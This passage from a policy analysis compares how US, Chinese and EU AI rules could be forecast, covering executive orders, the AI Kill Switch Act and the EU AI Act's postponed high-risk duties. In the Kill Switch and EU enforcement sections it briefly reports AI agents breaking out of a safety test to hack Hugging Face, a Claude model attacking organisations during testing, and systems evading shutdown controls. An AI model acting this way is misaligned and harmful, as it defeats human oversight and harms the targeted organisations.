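NIST's agreements with companies were a better guide to the order than its drafts. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department had announced agreements with frontier developers to test models before release through NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the order as largely an extension of that arrangement. The signed agreements showed what both the government and the companies would accept, which a request for comments does not.

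NIST documents can also foreshadow state laws and gain force through them. Texas's 2025 AI law gives companies a defence if they follow NIST's framework for managing AI risks, much as a Chinese regulator can judge a company against a voluntary standard.

Requests for comment carry more weight when they come from an agency that can punish companies. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for public comment on its policy on AI accuracy. Liu and Li point out that this makes inaccurate AI output a consumer protection matter. The FTC could act on that view without a new statute, so a forecaster should watch its first enforcement cases more closely than any bill on the subject.

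### Records that China lacks or hides

Lobbying is easier to trace in the United States than in China, where Sheehan had to reconstruct it from interviews and inference. In September 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that the Constitution already stops states from excessively burdening trade between states, and that this limits their AI laws. Transformer noticed that the draft order two months later made a closely similar argument. Anyone following the firm's publications would have had early notice of the legal theory, though probably not of the order. As evidence, the match has the same weakness as Sheehan's case studies, because firms publish many proposals that no official adopts.

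Spending totals are less useful for forecasting because they show how much the technology industry cares, but not which clauses it will win. Liu and Li report that the industry has spent more than $100 million on lobbying in recent years. In May it was either divided or only partly successful, since the access window ended up at 30 days rather than the 14 that some industry officials wanted.

Contracts and procurement rules often give dates. NSPM-11 set a 90-day deadline, 3 September, for the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and a 120-day deadline, 3 October, for a review of how agencies buy AI. Outsiders can therefore check whether the updated texts exist. China's military publishes nothing comparable about its suppliers.

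Budgets can help show whether a promise will become a programme. The June order is "subject to the availability of appropriations", and it directs officials only to look for grant money in existing programmes. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that NIST's testing centre had the staff to review every model in a 90-day window. If the next budget request doesn't include more money for staff, that would be good evidence that the reviews will stay small. Some of the work will stay hidden, though, because the NSA's test is classified and NSPM-11 has a classified annex.

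Hearings force officials and executives to answer questions they did not choose. Jensen Huang, for example, first acknowledged chip smuggling at the Senate hearing in December. Chinese legislators hold no such hearings. Within days of the cancelled signing, American reporters also knew who had telephoned the president, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows who spoke to Xi before the CAC dropped a clause.

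The extra records are more useful for explaining an American decision afterwards than for predicting it. On 20 May, a forecaster could not have learned from any filing or hearing that Sacks would call the next morning.

### A Chinese reading of American bills

Liu and Li, writing for Chinese readers in July 2026, study American policy much as China-watchers study Chinese policy. They go through the White House framework, the June order and what they call five core bills in Congress, and forecast that American lawmaking is tilting quickly towards putting safety first.

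Their main evidence is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, restrict or shut them down. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown after at least 10 deaths or more than $100 million in damage, or if a system hid from or evaded its own shutdown controls. A company that refused could face fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill came after OpenAI's agents broke out of a safety test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

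Liu and Li describe this as the two parties quickly reaching consensus. Two sponsors are weak evidence of consensus, because any member of Congress can introduce a bill and only a few percent pass. In China, by comparison, almost every bill that the State Council listed for submission in 2023 became law. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in mid-September. One of Liu and Li's five bills, Senator Edward Markey's "AI Accountability Agenda", is a list of priorities, not a bill.

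Foreign reporters made the same mistake about the Hangzhou ruling, giving a foreign document the weight that a similar one would carry at home. Liu and Li judged conflicts between institutions much better. They expected federal and state governments to keep fighting over jurisdiction, saw that Congress was unwilling to strip states of their powers, and noticed how far the override had narrowed.

### Scoring the early signs

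The table compares the main American signals with what followed by early December 2026.

| Early sign | What a reader would expect | What followed | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft order, November 2025 | A task force to sue states | Signed in December | At most six weeks |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Federal law that broadly overrides state AI laws | A House bill with a narrow override | 125 days to the bill |
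| Leaked draft order, May 2026 | Voluntary review of up to 90 days | Signed with 30 days | 11 days |
| House draft, June 2026 | A three-year override of state laws on AI development | The same narrower bill | 49 days |
| "Hoax" posts, September 2026 | No White House action on safety | A voluntary safety accord | 15 days |
| "Guardrails" remark, November 2026 | Federal limits on AI | Trump's rejection of "robust regulation" | About ten days |

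Draft orders were the best predictors, since one person could complete them by signing. The framework and the House draft needed the support of hundreds of legislators, and each lost much of its content in the process. CAC rules and China's national AI law differ in the same way, since regulators can finish the rules themselves.

None of the analysts here attached a probability to a forecast, so any score rests on an assumption. If Liu and Li's "safety first" in July meant a 40% chance that Washington would have a mandatory testing or licensing rule for frontier models by early December 2026, their Brier score is 0.16. Someone who gave 5%, after reading section 3 of the June order, would have scored 0.0025. However, Liu and Li set no deadline, and four months is a short time for Congress. The Kill Switch Act could still pass after another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

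## The European Union: late standards and postponed obligations

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and required many high-risk AI systems to meet its main requirements from 2 August 2026. Companies needed technical standards to comply, but the committee writing them was already behind schedule. In July 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the requirements by 16 months for some systems and 12 months for others. Anyone following the committee's work could anticipate the delay well before the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it.

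### Why companies wait for the standards

A system counts as high-risk because of its use, for example in education or critical infrastructure, or because it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device. Its provider must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Lawmakers deliberately kept these requirements general. Article 9, for example, requires that the risk left after precautions be "judged to be acceptable". Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) explain in their online guide *Standard Setting*, since updated, that a standard could specify to whom the risk must be acceptable and how to judge it.

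CEN and CENELEC, two bodies independent of the EU institutions, write the standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission then checks each standard against the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities and courts presume it complies with the matching legal requirement. Like China's recommended standards, the European ones are voluntary, but a company that ignores them has to prove its compliance some other way, which usually costs more.

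For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing. Most estimated that complying with a single standard takes about 12 months, even with outside help, and JTC 21 was working on about 35 standards. Companies have an interest in asking for more time, and some medical firms used to strict rules were more confident. But the committee's schedule would have made it hard to give companies even six months.

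### How the dates slipped

The Commission formally requested the standards on 22 May 2023 and wanted them by 30 April 2025. On the day the Act came into force, Brandstätter reported in *Deadline for AI standards to be postponed, EU standards chief says* (2024) that the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, now expected them at the end of 2025. The last date in the table comes from CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), and Pouget and colleagues record the others.

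| Date given | Who gave it | Standards expected | Gap to 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission | 30 April 2025 | 15 months before |
| August 2024 | Hallensleben | End of 2025 | 7 months before |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC | Partly in 2026 | Less than 7 months before, for some |
| May 2025 | Internal committee timeline, as reported in the press | Mostly just after 2 August 2026 | None |
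| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 2 to 5 months after |

The expected finish date moved back by about 12 months in less than 15 months, so the committee was barely getting closer to finishing. By August 2024, the gap had already fallen below the 12 months that companies wanted, even before counting the Commission's own check, which can take several months.

A base rate would also have suggested that the standards would be late. Kilian and colleagues cite a median of 28.5 months from the Commission's request to a finished standard, which in this case would mean October 2025. Adding three months for the Commission's check and 12 for companies to adapt gives January 2027, five months too late.

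Even that is optimistic, because the median is for one standard and companies needed a set. The Commission's request covered ten topics. If each had an even chance of being finished by October 2025, and the ten were independent, the chance that all were finished would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. One committee was writing them all, so they were not independent and the true chance was higher, but still below 50%.

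In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their work by giving six of the most delayed draft standards to a small group of experts and cutting a stage from the process. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reported that several committee members thought this could undermine consensus. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *EU's AI standard setters face hard balancing act with disappointment in sight* that even standards delivered on time might not cover all the Act's rules.

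### Who forecast the postponement

Lawmakers could have responded to the late standards without changing the law. Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" as a substitute, or lawmakers could have let the duties apply without standards. Pouget (2023), in *The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards*, considered the second possibility more than three years before the duties were due. He expected national authorities to decide case by case, slowly and inconsistently. He identified the standards bottleneck but did not mention a postponement.

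The German technology association Bitkom warned in December 2024 that the standards might appear only after the duties applied (*Status und Herausforderungen bei der Standardisierung von Hochrisiko-Anforderungen der KI-VO*, "Status and challenges of standardising the AI Act's high-risk requirements"). On 24 March 2025, Kilian and colleagues wrote that lawmakers could postpone the duties "as a last resort" if delays continued and many companies were unprepared. They cited the EU's one-year postponement of its medical device rules in 2020 as a precedent, though the reason then was the pandemic.

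The forecast came about eight months before the Commission's proposal and 16 months before the new law. It was conditional and gave no probability, and the three warned companies not to rely on it. They also recommended adjusting the deadlines, so it is hard to separate what they expected from what they wanted. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association, whose members would gain from a delay, but he also runs a company that tests AI systems, which might not gain.

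Industry groups then asked outright for the delay. Bitkom's *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen* ("Creating competitive AI Act standards", 2025), published in May, made a longer implementation period its first recommendation. In June ZVEI (2025), which represents Germany's electrical industry, asked the EU to tie the deadlines to the availability of standards. Five months later the European Commission proposed such a link. Lobbying papers were therefore a good guide to the form of the proposal, though lobbyists ask for many things they never get.

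A reader of speeches would have had less warning. After the first reports of a possible delay, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the EU had to make sure it was "preparing everything in time for the next steps", as quoted by Smith, who chairs an AI standards consortium. This most naturally meant that the August 2026 date still stood. Official statements varied, though, and on 6 June 2025 the Commission acknowledged that it did not rule out postponing parts of the Act.

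The forecast had two parts, which needed different evidence:

chance of postponement = (chance standards are late × chance of postponement if late) + (chance standards are on time × chance of postponement if on time)

Suppose that in March 2025 a reader saw a 90% chance that the standards would be late, a 40% chance that lawmakers would postpone the duties if they were, and a 5% chance that lawmakers would postpone them if the standards were on time. The reader's forecast of postponement would have been about 37%. If the committee's later announcements had made lateness certain, the forecast would have risen only to 40%. The larger uncertainty was whether lawmakers would respond by postponing the duties. The evidence on that came from press reports in May 2025 that the Commission was considering a pause, from Poland's call for one in June, and from the Commission's acknowledgement. The duties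 were postponed, so someone who stayed at 37% would have had a Brier score of 0.40, and someone who trusted the speeches and gave 10% would have scored 0.81.

### From proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. That week, at the committee's meeting in Copenhagen, Commission representatives were still stressing the urgency of the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. Under the timetable Hallensleben (2025) presented on the day of the proposal, experts would work through comments on the drafts until about mid-2026.

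Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, approved the final text in June 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July as the date it took effect, six days before the original deadline. Until then, a company that had correctly forecast the postponement and stopped preparing would have been taking a legal risk.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones obligations to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Lawmakers gave late standards as a reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. They replaced the Commission's proposed link to the availability of standards with fixed dates. So Kilian and colleagues were right that a postponement was possible, while ZVEI's request was a better guide to the proposal than to the final law.

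Following the standards work would not have revealed the regulation's other provisions. In response to "nudification" apps, lawmakers used the regulation to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They also softened the duty to train staff in AI.

If the standards are finished in the last quarter of 2026, companies will have 11 to 14 months before December 2027, minus the time the Commission takes to check them. Another delay of a few months would recreate the problem of 2025, although lawmakers wrote that they wanted to avoid further postponement.

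### What the texts did not reveal

The postponement did not change the duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission had not requested standards for these models but used a code of practice, and independent experts had published its second draft by December 2024. The Commission's AI Office gained its powers to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. Anyone who had predicted from the late standards that the whole Act would be postponed would have been wrong about the companies that make the most capable models.

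The code was also a weaker guide to enforcement than a standard would be. In the 2026 regulation, lawmakers describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" because the codes do not grant a presumption of conformity. Companies can still show that they comply by relying on a code that the Commission has found adequate. A safety commitment that lasted from one draft to the next would therefore show what signatories might have to promise, but not which failures the AI Office would punish or which company it would investigate first.

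OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed that summer that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was looking into both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, adds that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and asked them about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

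On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The October requests gave 51 days' notice of the reported plan, and the companies' own disclosures gave more. No draft or standard had singled out either company.

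It is still uncertain whether the Act applies. It exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers have questioned whether the Commission has authority over them. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A forecast that an investigation will open by 31 January 2027 is easy to check, but a forecast of a fine would depend on an unsettled legal question.

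### Would the same method work in China?

Three features made the European forecast possible, and China shares them only in part.

| Feature | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Dates known in advance | Two years' notice of the high-risk duties | Dates appear with the final rule: 171 days' notice for AI labels, 96 for companion apps. The national AI law has no date |
| Visible committee work | Target dates public; working drafts confidential | TC260 publishes drafts for comment, but late in the process |
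| Rules that depend on standards | Companies need standards for the presumption of conformity | Regulators can judge companies' filings before standards exist |

Even in Europe the committee's work was only partly visible. Its experts are bound by confidentiality, and Bitkom complained that companies outside the committee could not see the drafts. Smith writes in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that the delay surprised few insiders, but that outsiders had to work out the situation from minutes and draft work programmes. But the forecast needed only the expected dates, which the chair and the standards bodies gave in public.

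The biggest difference between the EU and China is how much their rules depend on standards. The CAC issued its rules on generative AI and on companions before the detailed standards existed. A reader who applied the European reasoning would have forecast a postponement, but the CAC went ahead on schedule. The labelling rules are a partial exception because they came with a mandatory standard, so a delay to one might have held up the other.

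A Chinese postponement would also be harder to predict, because the CAC could probably change a date with a single notice. The EU needed eight months and votes in two institutions to change the dates in its Act, and it published the proposal and Parliament's amendments along the way.
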